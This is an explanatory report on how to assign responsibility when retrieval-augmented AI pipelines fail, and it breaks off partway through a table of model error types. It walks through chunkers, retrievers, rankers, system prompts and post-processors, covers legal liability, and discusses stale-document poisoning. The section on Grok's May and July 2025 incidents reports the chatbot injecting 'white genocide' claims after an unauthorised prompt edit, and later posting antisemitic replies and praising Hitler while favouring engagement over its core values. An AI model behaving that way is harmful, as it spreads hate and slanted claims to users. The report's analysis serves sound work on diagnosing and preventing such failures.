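# Assigning responsibility for failures in retrieval-augmented AI pipelines

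## The parts of a retrieval pipeline and the meanings of responsibility

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents. Software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Organisations use RAG for material that the model's training data does not contain, such as staff handbooks and internal procedures. They can replace a document without retraining the model, and the answer can cite the passage it is based on. Each part of the pipeline works on the output of earlier parts, so a wrong answer may result from an error several steps earlier.

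The parts often come from different companies. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, describe many of the steps as calls to third-party services. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combined search services from Amazon with a ranking model from Cohere. When such a pipeline gives bad advice, the technical and legal questions of who is responsible may have different answers.

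### Six components

| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Chunker | The documents, before anyone asks a question | Short passages, or chunks, ready for search |
| Retriever | The question and the stored chunks | The chunks most similar to the question, in order |
| Ranker | The question and the retrieved chunks | A reordered, shorter list |
| System prompt | Nothing at run time; someone writes it in advance | Standing instructions that go to the model with every question |
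| Model | The system prompt, the question and the ranker's chunks | A draft answer |
| Post-processor | The draft answer, usually with the question and the chunks | The answer, a changed answer or a refusal |

Researchers divide the pipeline into slightly different parts. Naveed and colleagues list a separate stage that rewrites the question before the search, and they treat the system prompt and the model as one "generator". Separating the prompt from the model helps when assigning responsibility, because the company that runs the pipeline (the deployer) usually writes the prompt, while an outside supplier trains the model.

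### One question, step by step

Suppose an employer's handbook says, "Employees receive 16 weeks of parental leave." After two paragraphs about notice periods and forms, it says, "Staff working under 20 hours a week receive 8 weeks." An employee asks the company chatbot, "I work 15 hours a week. How much parental leave do I get?" The right answer is 8 weeks.

The chunker split the handbook long before the question arrived. It cut the text into chunks of 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), each repeating the last 25 tokens of the chunk before, so that a sentence on a boundary might still appear whole. But the two paragraphs about forms are longer than the overlap, so the rule and its exception are in different chunks, and the chunk with the exception does not mention parental leave. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity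 of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, used the same chunk size and overlap in a pipeline modelled on industry practice, taking both settings from the best configuration in earlier work on the same documents that they studied.

This sort of break occurs in real test data. Leung and colleagues describe a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the retriever missed it.

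The retriever compares the question with every stored chunk by means of embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a chunk's vector *c*:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

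The measure can match texts that share no words. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the query "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing in 1969, but only 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares several words with the query.

The retriever then sorts the chunks by score and keeps the best *k*, a step known as top-*k* selection. Even a useful chunk drops out if *k* others score higher. Here *k* is 10, the default maximum in OpenAI's search service. The chunk with the 16-week rule comes near the top. The chunk with the exception matches the question on working hours but not on parental leave, and it comes ninth. If *k* were 8, the value that Leung and colleagues chose, the retriever would have dropped this chunk before it reached the ranker.

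The ranker compares the question with each of the ten chunks more closely, reorders them and passes on five, none of which contains the exception. Five is a typical number of chunks to pass on. Leung and colleagues passed on five, as did the pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and Amazon's cloud service returns up to five by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*.

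Passing on only some of the ten chunks lowers the risk that irrelevant ones will mislead the model. Leung and colleagues found cases in which irrelevant but highly ranked chunks led the model to a false answer. The context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, also limits the number of chunks, because it has to hold the system prompt, the question, the chunks and the answer. That limit hardly matters here, since ten chunks of 128 tokens come to 1,280 tokens, and OpenAI's file-search tool by default adds up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each.

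The next part is the system prompt, which tells the model to answer directly and cite its source. Leung and colleagues gave their model much the same instructions, and also told it to admit when it did not know. In this example, the model has a question from a 15-hour employee and five chunks. One chunk grants employees 16 weeks, and none of them limits the grant. The model answers "16 weeks" and cites the handbook.

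The post-processor checks whether the source text supports that answer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial check of this kind, which scores each answer for grounding (agreement with the source text) and for relevance to the question. With both thresholds set at 0.7, the check blocks any answer that falls below the threshold on either score. The application supplies the source text, in this case the five chunks. An answer that repeats a sentence from one of them should score well, and the post-processor approves it.

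The employee reads "16 weeks", sees a genuine citation and books a nursery place from week 17.

Every setting in the pipeline can reasonably be defended, though the chunk size is perhaps the hardest to defend. OpenAI's default chunks are 800 tokens long with an overlap of 400, and chunks of that size might well have kept the two sentences together. Short chunks also have a known remedy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends adding a little context from the document to each chunk before embedding it, and reports that this cut retrieval failures among the top 20 chunks by 35% on average. Still, larger chunks cause other problems because they mix topics, and an engineer who chose 128 tokens because that size had worked best in a published comparison was not careless.

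A routine inspection might not have helped either. Chunking can break up an answer before retrieval begins, so *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a check, run after chunking, that the evidence for each test question is still recoverable. Such a check could find the 8-week sentence whole, in a chunk of its own, even though the chunk no longer identifies the sentence's subject.

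### Fault and failure

Engineers have long distinguished problems inside a system from failures in the service it delivers to users. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. These definitions apply at each level, so a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it.

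Two of these words, "failure" and "fault", matter most for a retrieval pipeline. A failure is a wrong or unsafe result that leaves the pipeline. A fault is a component's departure from what it should do with the input it received, so later components are not blamed for the mistakes of earlier ones. A model that answers sensibly from five bad chunks has no fault, however wrong its answer is. Naveed and colleagues use nearly the same test, calling a stage faulty when its output deviates from the expected behaviour for a given input.

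Pipelines often produce correct answers even when one of their stages is faulty. In 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines, Naveed and colleagues found at least one faulty stage in 37%, and more than a third of those runs still produced a correct answer. In their example, an employee asks what GDPR, the European data-protection law, stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the model answers correctly from its training data. Nobody notices the fault until someone asks about a company procedure that no training data could cover. A team that looks only at wrong answers will miss many of these faults.

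Conversely, Avižienis and colleagues allow that a system may comply with its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The leave answer comes close to this. The model and the post-processor did what they should with what they received. The chunker did too if its job was to produce 128-token pieces, but it has a fault if its job was to produce passages that make sense on their own. The ranker is harder to judge. A sentence granting 8 weeks to people who work under 20 hours is plainly relevant to someone who works 15, if the reader guesses what the weeks are for.

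The failure is indisputable, but the location of the fault depends on what was or wasn't written down about each component's job. The word "adjudged" in the 2004 definition reflects this, since it makes identifying a fault a matter of judgment.

### Four questions about responsibility

When the employee learns that the leave ends after 8 weeks, people at the company will ask who is responsible. They could be asking which component caused the failure, which one could have caught it, who had the duty to prevent it, or who must now repair the damage or pay for it. Good answers might be, in order, the chunker, the ranker, the manager in charge of the chatbot and the employer as a company.

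Most of these distinctions are older than AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility, a division drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI has a similar list. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harms in human-AI military teams, phrases that list as questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something about it, and who is liable.

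Porter and colleagues require only that an actor or event be *a* cause of the outcome. The test they suggest is whether it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. The chunker's cut passes this test, because the exception would have stayed with the rule without it. The ranker's limit of five probably passes, although the model might have ignored the exception if it arrived without its subject, and finding out would require a rerun. The post-processor's approval passes because the answer could not have reached the employee without it. The retriever's success in finding the 16-week rule also passes, although nobody would call it a mistake.

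Porter and colleagues made the test broad to avoid disputes over which cause mattered most, so it produces a long, unranked list of causes. Leung and colleagues needed a single label for each wrong answer in their data, so their annotators chose the earliest stage that showed erroneous behaviour. In the leave case that would be the chunker, if its behaviour counts as an error at all. This rule is useful to an engineer deciding where to start repairs, but it is a poor guide to how much each part contributed.

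A component's ability to catch the failure depends on the information it received. The ranker was the last component to receive the question, the rule and the exception together. The post-processor was best placed to stop the answer but had the least chance of doing so, because the text it received did not include the exception. The model's chance was somewhere between the ranker's and the post-processor's. It had the employee's hours, and it could have warned that part-time staff may come under a different rule if the system prompt had left more room for warnings.

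None of the four senses of responsibility in Porter and colleagues quite covers this ability to intervene. Hart had a further sense, "capacity-responsibility", but it refers to psychological capacities such as understanding and self-control. Porter and colleagues include the ability to intervene through a condition on roles, which is that a task or duty should be practically achievable with the actor's capabilities and support. This condition guards against the familiar injustice of the last person in a long chain taking the blame for everyone. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. If the employer had put a clerk after the post-processor to read each answer beside its citation, the clerk would have been in much the same position.

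Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The ranker has the task of ordering chunks, but only a person or an organisation can have the duty to see that part-time staff get correct answers about their leave. The natural candidate is the manager who put the chatbot into service, though the company may never have given anyone that duty. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, lists three ways in which the assignment of roles can go wrong: a responsibility may be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. For example, the personnel department might assume that the engineers had tested questions from part-time staff, while the engineers assumed that the personnel department had.

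The difference between causing a failure and breaching a duty is clearest when a supplier is involved. Suppose a vendor supplied the chunker and promised only that it would produce pieces of a certain length. The chunker helped cause the failure, but the vendor broke no promise. On Porter and colleagues' account, moral blame also requires that the person could have acted otherwise and was in a position to foresee the result. An engineer who left the ranker's limit at a usual value of five could have chosen ten, but could hardly have foreseen this particular answer.

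Liability to pay for harm follows its own rules. As Porter and colleagues summarise the common law, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. But the law also makes some people pay for what others did, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* notes that a party can bear this vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally to the harm.

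A tribunal can decide who must pay for a chatbot's error without examining how the chatbot works. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had given no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the ruling did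 not depend on it.

The tribunal held the airline responsible despite the link to the correct rule, because it saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. An employer whose chatbot cites a true but incomplete sentence would seem to have an even weaker excuse, although an employment dispute could be decided differently from one over a plane ticket.

Finally, someone may be responsible for repair without being responsible in any other sense. The employer might owe the employee compensation or extra leave, and its engineers might change the chunker. The easiest repair may well be for the personnel department to change "8 weeks" in the handbook to "8 weeks of parental leave", even though the handbook contained no mistake.

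## Faults in the chunker, retriever and ranker

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) is an early catalogue of failures in these pipelines, based on three that Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues built. These were a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical system that they tested with 1,000 questions. Three of the seven failure points arise before the model starts to write. The collection may not contain the answer, the retriever may rank the right document too low to return it, or the retrieved text may drop out before it reaches the model. The list has no separate entry for the chunker, but Barnett and colleagues warn that very small chunks make some questions unanswerable and very long ones add noise to the answers.

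Of the 16 error types in Leung and colleagues' classification, three belong to the chunker (E1 to E3), three to the retriever (E4 to E6) and two to the ranker (E7 and E8).

### The chunker

A chunker's main settings are where it may cut, how long a chunk may be and how much text neighbouring chunks share. The simplest method counts tokens and cuts whenever it reaches the length limit. Other methods cut only between sentences, follow the document's headings and paragraphs, or look for a change of topic by comparing the embeddings of neighbouring sentences.

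Overchunking (E1) produces pieces too small to make sense alone. Leung and colleagues tested a question about which platform a company called Sunrise Holidays had introduced in April 2019. The chunk began with "The launch of this user-friendly platform", just after the sentence that named an online booking platform. The model replied that the context did not specify the platform.

Context mismatch (E3) separates a statement from the words that identify its subject. In the typhoon case, one chunk contained the explanation that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The retriever instead returned a chunk that named the Philippines but described its location only in general terms, and the model attributed the typhoons to location, climate and topography. E3 is hard to distinguish from E1, since the Sunrise Holidays chunk had also lost its subject when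 the text was split.

Underchunking (E2) is the opposite error, in which a chunk covers several topics. In one example, the model was asked what system a cleaning company had for safeguarding its assets. It should have answered that it could not tell, but it answered "risk management framework" because the chunks contained so much loosely related text about business risks.

Large chunks also make the right passage harder to find, because most retrievers store a single vector for each chunk. Suppose, for simplicity, that this vector is the average of one vector per topic, and that the topics are unrelated, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. A question that matches one of *n* topics perfectly then has a cosine similarity of 1/√*n* with the chunk, which is 1 for one topic, about 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. The same dilution occurs in real embedding models, although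 they do not simply average.

A pipeline can lose an answer during chunking, before anyone asks a question. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that the answers to 23 of 500 test questions were lost when chunks were 80 tokens long, compared with 3 at 140 tokens. Part of the cause was a filter that discarded very short leftover pieces.

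No single chunk size suits every question. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, compared sizes from 64 to 2,048 tokens and had a language model judge which of two retrieved passages was more helpful. Across all queries, every size won about half of its comparisons, but exam-style questions did best with 128-token chunks, while scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048. A question about parental leave resembles an exam-style question, but the right answer depends on text two paragraphs away, so the engineer who sets the chunk size would need to know both what employees ask and how the handbook states its exceptions.

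Overlap between chunks is a common precaution, and Leung and colleagues recommend a small amount to guard against context mismatch, but the evidence for it is weak. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that overlap did not measurably improve answer quality, and that a 20% overlap meant storing 25% more chunks. Splitting text between sentences did work better than using fixed token windows. Their retriever matched weighted words instead of comparing dense embeddings, so the results may not hold for every pipeline.

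### The retriever

The retriever's settings include the embedding model, the number *k* of chunks to return and the index search method. An exact search compares the question with every stored chunk. An approximate search examines only some of them, which is much faster but can miss the closest match. In Stepanyan and McDermott's tests, exact search won about 59% of comparisons but handled less than one query a second on the full collection. The best approximate index won about 54% at around 50 queries a second.

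Two standard measures describe what a cut-off at *k* keeps and what it lets in:

recall at *k* = relevant chunks among the first *k* / all relevant chunks in the collection

precision at *k* = relevant chunks among the first *k* / *k*

The parental-leave question has two relevant chunks, the 16-week rule and the 8-week exception. If the retriever lists the rule second and the exception ninth, the measures are as follows.

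| Cut-off | Relevant chunks kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | The rule | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| *k* = 8 | The rule | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| *k* = 10 | The rule and the exception | 2/2 = 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

Raising *k* never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. Many teams use a looser measure, the hit rate, which counts a question as a success if at least one retrieved chunk comes from the right source. The leave question succeeds by that measure at every cut-off in the table, including the two that omit the exception.

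Missed retrieval (E4) means that a necessary chunk is absent from the list. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about the financing of two companies, where all the top-ranked chunks concerned the same company. Low relevance (E5) means that the chunks relate only loosely to the question. When asked for the year of a company's governance report, the retriever returned many chunks from the report, but none gave its date, and the model guessed from years in the text. Semantic drift (E6) means that chunks match the question's words but miss its intent. For a question about the prison terms of two defendants, the retriever returned text on both cases but not the second defendant's term. All three examples lacked a necessary chunk, so these types overlap too.

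*Failing Forward* examined the worst-performing quarter of queries in four years of a standard retrieval benchmark. Common reasons for difficulty were a need for numerical data, specific product terms and an ambiguous subject. Handbook questions about hours and weeks would often need numerical data.

The geometry of embeddings also limits which chunks a retriever can return together. If embeddings had only two dimensions, each chunk would be a point on a circle. With four chunks A, B, C and D in that order around the circle, the two closest to any question would be neighbours, so no question could retrieve A and C as its top two, even if the answer needed exactly those. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) establishes a general link between the number of dimensions and the sets of chunks that a retriever can return. Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain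 Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, notes that most modern retrievers use a single vector per text and share this limit unless the vectors are large enough. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the limit matters most in large collections where answers combine otherwise unrelated chunks.

After any of these errors, the ranker receives a full list of plausible chunks, usually on the right topic, with nothing to indicate that one is missing. It cannot add the missing chunk because it only reorders the list.

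### The ranker

A retriever computes the vectors for its chunks before it receives the question. A ranker processes the question together with one chunk or the whole list, which takes longer but allows a closer comparison. Pipelines therefore tend to use the retriever for high recall and the ranker for better precision. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) also follows this design. The ranker's main setting is the number of chunks it passes on.

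A fair measure of a ranker's recall divides by the number of relevant chunks in the list it received, as *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) does. In the leave example, a ranker that receives ten chunks and passes on five, including the rule but not the exception, has a recall of 1/2. If the retriever had returned only the first eight chunks, which don't include the exception, the ranker could have passed on the same five and scored 1/1. The model would receive the same text in both cases, but the ranker dropped the exception in the first case and the retriever missed it in the second.

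Leung and colleagues use "low recall" (E7) for a ranker that drops a necessary chunk. In one example, the question was which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The retriever had found the chunk that gave H. Price's sentence as eight years, but the ranker placed it below the cut-off. The model's answer named the other defendant, who had received four years, but also included a statement that the context did not mention Price's sentence. "Low precision" (E8) means that irrelevant chunks rank highly and reach the model. In one case, the model answered that a retailer traded on the New York Stock Exchange because several chunks mentioned New York, although the documents did not name an exchange.

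A ranker can also fail to return a usable list. In *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?* (2026), one language model used as a ranker produced a valid top five for only 44.1% of 1,384 queries. Its score on the completed queries was misleading because the failures were not random. When a ranker fails this way, the generator's input depends on whether someone programmed a fallback, such as keeping the retriever's order.

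Passing more chunks to the model raises recall but does not always improve the answers. When *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* increased the number of chunks from two to five, the hit rate rose from 0.726 to 0.834. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, peaked at 0.540 with three chunks and fell to 0.426 with five. The model was small and accepted only 512 tokens, so some of the decline may come from text that did not fit. Bennani and Moslonka used a more capable model and found that quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of context and was only 4–5% lower at 10,000.

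A long context can itself reduce a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small open models on several tasks and added 30,000 tokens of blank space to the context, which contained almost nothing to distract them. Both models' performance still fell by at least 7% on every task. The leave chatbot's ten short chunks contain far fewer tokens, so the main reason for passing on only five is still the risk of misleading the model.

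Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured that risk directly. They gave a model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer, and defined

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines | *q*, *p*)

Adding one highly distracting passage (a score above 0.8) beside the correct one lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. Passages that scored below 0.2 lowered it much less. Precision at *k* counts both kinds as irrelevant, so two rankers with the same precision can affect the model's accuracy very differently.

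Irrelevant passages near the top of a reranked list were more distracting, on average, than those near the top of the retriever's own list. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the ranker place highly is especially likely to mislead the model. *UNREAL* (2026) likewise found that retrieved distractors did more harm than random ones, and that the gap grew with the number of chunks.

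The amount of noise a model can tolerate also depends on its training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents reduced a model's factual scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. A ranker's supplier therefore cannot choose the best cut-off without knowing which model will receive the chunks.

### How often each component is at fault

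Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and classified the 832 answers that their software marked as wrong. Software also assigned the labels below, using fixed rules and a small language model. Its label for the responsible component matched the human annotators' label in only 57.8% of the cases they checked.

| Component | Errors by type | Total | Share |
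|---|---|---|---|
| Chunker | E1 overchunking 0, E2 underchunking 32, E3 context mismatch 207 | 239 | 28.7% |
| Retriever | E4 missed retrieval 229, E5 low relevance 33, E6 semantic drift 0 | 262 | 31.5% |
| Ranker | E7 low recall 53, E8 low precision 6 | 59 | 7.1% |
| System prompt and model | E9 to E16 | 272 | 32.7% |

The paper reports 29.7% for the chunker, but its counts give 28.7%. With either figure, the software traced about two thirds of the wrong answers to components that run before the model.

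These proportions change with the documents. On a Chinese version of the same test, the ranker's share was 31% and the chunker's 15%. On a set of Wikipedia questions, the chunker had no errors because people had already divided the documents into self-contained paragraphs. The low figure for rankers in the table therefore does not show that rankers are reliable in general.

The division between chunker and retriever is the least certain part of the table. When a chunk loses its subject, the chunker reports no error, and the first visible symptom is the retriever's low score for the chunk with the answer. That score may be correct for the text the retriever received, because a passage about "the country" is a weak match for a question about the Philippines. An engineer who sees that the retriever failed to return a relevant passage may still blame the embedding model.

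Leung and colleagues separate the two by listing the concepts in the question and checking whether the chunks that contain the answer also contain those concepts. If fewer than 80% appear, their software labels the error as chunking. The typhoon chunk doesn't name the country, so if the list contained only the Philippines and typhoons, the result would be 50%.

*Adaptive Chunking* (2026) shows the same dependence experimentally. It changed only the chunker and kept the retriever and model constant. Retrieval completeness rose from 58.1% to 67.7%, and the pipeline answered 65 of 99 questions instead of 49. A team that looked only at the retrieval score would have attributed the gain to a better retriever.

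Leung and colleagues then tried to repair their pipeline. They cut text between sentences, retrieved more chunks and passed more of them on. The total number of errors fell from 832 to 534. The chunker's errors fell to 88, the retriever's to 130 and the ranker's to 28. Errors in the system prompt and model rose slightly, to 288, perhaps because some questions that had failed at an earlier step now failed at the last one. Since they made the changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

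### Stale and contradictory documents

Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the document collection from their classification, so their counts do not show how common those faults are. In Stepanyan and McDermott's tests, however, the choice of documents affected retrieval quality more than chunk size or index type did.

Suppose the employer raises parental leave from 16 weeks to 18, uploads a new handbook and forgets to remove the old one. The handbooks' sentences on parental leave differ by a single number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions have almost the same similarity to a question about it. The retriever therefore has no basis for ranking the new one higher.

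Rankers often place outdated passages above current ones. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rankers on questions about current facts, each with one up-to-date Wikipedia passage and fifty unsuitable ones. Of the unsuitable passages that the rankers placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated. That share would be high by chance if most of the fifty were outdated, but the rankers made these mistakes even though they had the date of every passage. Rewriting the best ranker's instructions raised its score on changing facts from 62 to 79 out of 100, but slightly lowered its score on questions where dates did not matter.

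The model may follow an outdated document even when it would answer correctly without one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 83 of the medical questions without documents, and a single outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. These documents were genuine and had once been correct, unlike the false documents that outsiders can plant deliberately.

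Keeping both versions in the context is also risky. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested sentences that differed from the correct one only by a number. One such sentence among fifty distractors cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two thirds. With both versions present, the model can at least warn the user that they contradict each other. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scores whether the model gives this warning. Silently picking one side or inventing a reason why both can be true counts as a failure.

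It is not obvious which component is at fault here. *ConflictRAG* (2026) observes that pipelines implicitly assume that retrieved documents agree, so no one is assigned to check. The document collection is an input to the pipeline, not one of its six components. If the retriever's job is to return relevant text, it does that job when it returns the old handbook. The fault most naturally lies with whoever maintains the documents, since that person knows when a rule stopped applying.

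That knowledge still has to reach the later components. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone changed the models' answers only a little. With an explicit statement of when the old guidance had stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases and another in at least 47. *NuggetIndex* (2026) attaches a validity period to each stored fact and raised the share of currently valid evidence by 9 percentage points, to 93%, without reducing recall.

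Responsibility can be assigned by tracing the validity dates. If the personnel department never recorded that the 16-week rule had expired, the collection is at fault. If it did record the date and the chunker dropped it when cutting the handbook, the chunker is at fault. A ranker that receives correct dates and ignores them is at fault only if it was supposed to use them. If the dates are wrong, the fault is again in the collection, and wrong dates can be worse than none. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a ranker that favoured recent documents cut the harm by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate, but incorrect dates could make it favour the outdated text.

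Some contradictions have no technical solution. The handbook might specify 18 weeks of leave while a local agreement, also in force, specifies 20. A ranker can put one above the other, but only the employer can decide which applies. There is also no technical solution when the collection contains no answer, the first failure point on Barnett and colleagues' list. For example, changing the chunker, retriever or ranker won't help if the employer has never decided how much leave temporary staff receive.

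## Faults in the system prompt, model and post-processor

When the documents contain no answer, the pipeline can still avoid a failure by telling the user so. This requires a system prompt with an instruction to decline, a model that detects when it lacks an answer, and a post-processor that leaves the refusal intact.

### The system prompt

The system prompt determines when the model should decline to answer, which source takes priority when sources conflict, and how much doubt an answer should express. In their prompt, Leung and colleagues instructed the model to answer concisely from the context, to reply "I don't know!" if it does not know, and to give only the answer, without explanation.

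Each instruction is sensible, but together they rule out the reply the 15-hour employee needed, something like "16 weeks, but these passages may not cover part-time staff." A model that obeys has to choose between a bare "16 weeks" and "I don't know!" The prompt's only worked example is about the capital of France and has the answer in the first document, so the model sees no example of declining to answer.

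An instruction about which source to trust can be right for one pipeline and wrong for another. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt of xAI's Grok 4, which tells the model to trust its own knowledge about its identity "even if search results are about Grok". This keeps internet jokes about Grok from influencing what it says about itself. In the leave chatbot, a general instruction to prefer the model's own knowledge would be harmful, because the employer's rules are in the handbook and not in the training data.

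Some instructions conflict only in certain cases. Suppose the leave chatbot's prompt includes both "Use only the handbook" and "Always give the employee a helpful answer." The model can follow both until someone asks a question that the handbook does not cover. A team that tests only answerable questions will miss the conflict. Because the model cannot obey both instructions in that case, the fault is in the prompt, which should have given one of them priority.

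### Grok's failures in May and July 2025

Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X and can draw on other posts and web searches. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt early on 14 May. The company's statement, which IT-Online quotes, said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised tighter review, since whoever made the change had got round the existing process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. On xAI's own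 account, then, the prompt was faulty and so were the controls over who could edit it.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added obsolete instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to understand the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

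The obsolete instructions called for matching the user's tone, an ordinary request to make of a chatbot, as well as truth-seeking and neutrality. Grok could have followed all of them in most conversations, but not in a thread full of extremist posts. xAI found that Grok prioritized engagement and earlier posts in the thread over its core values.

The ablations suggest that the three lines were necessary for the failure, but they do not rule out a fault in the model, because a different model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model at least as much as the prompt. In a statement the same day, quoted by CBS News, xAI mentioned blocking hate speech before Grok posts and improving the model's training. Within a few days, the company had pointed to the post-processor, the model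 and the instructions.

Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had new instructions to assume that some media information was biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper later put 41 political questions to Grok under several of its past system prompts. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This is good evidence that a few lines of instructions can change the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

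But it does not confirm xAI's explanation of the July failure. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness is missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Outsiders could not see the code that added the line, or rerun the offending replies with and without it. In the May case, xAI did not name the person who changed the prompt.

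The newspaper also had to use Grok's API, the interface through which other programs call a model, and an API may not behave like the public chatbot. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. A few months earlier, Grok 4's average on the web had risen from 33.2 to 71.0 within two weeks, while its API score stayed at 24.8. The researchers could not find out why.

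xAI is not the only company whose documents leave such gaps. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 names families of models but not the dated versions that customers use. An auditor therefore cannot tell which version produced the published safety scores.

The first repair can also lead people to blame the wrong component. Later in July, xAI described two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. These faults involved the search results and the model's reasoning, but xAI's immediate fix was to change the prompt (Willison, 2025). The company said a fix to the model itself was "in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

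### The model

The 272 wrong answers, out of 832, that Leung and colleagues traced to the system prompt and model fall into eight types.

| Type | Example from the tests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| E9 Abstention failure | States that a company raised no funds, although the chunks do not mention fundraising | 6 |
| E10 Fabricated content | Gives a previously healthy patient a history of Parkinson's disease | 34 |
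| E11 Parametric overreliance (using training knowledge instead of the documents) | Calculates a company's liabilities from general financial knowledge | 4 |
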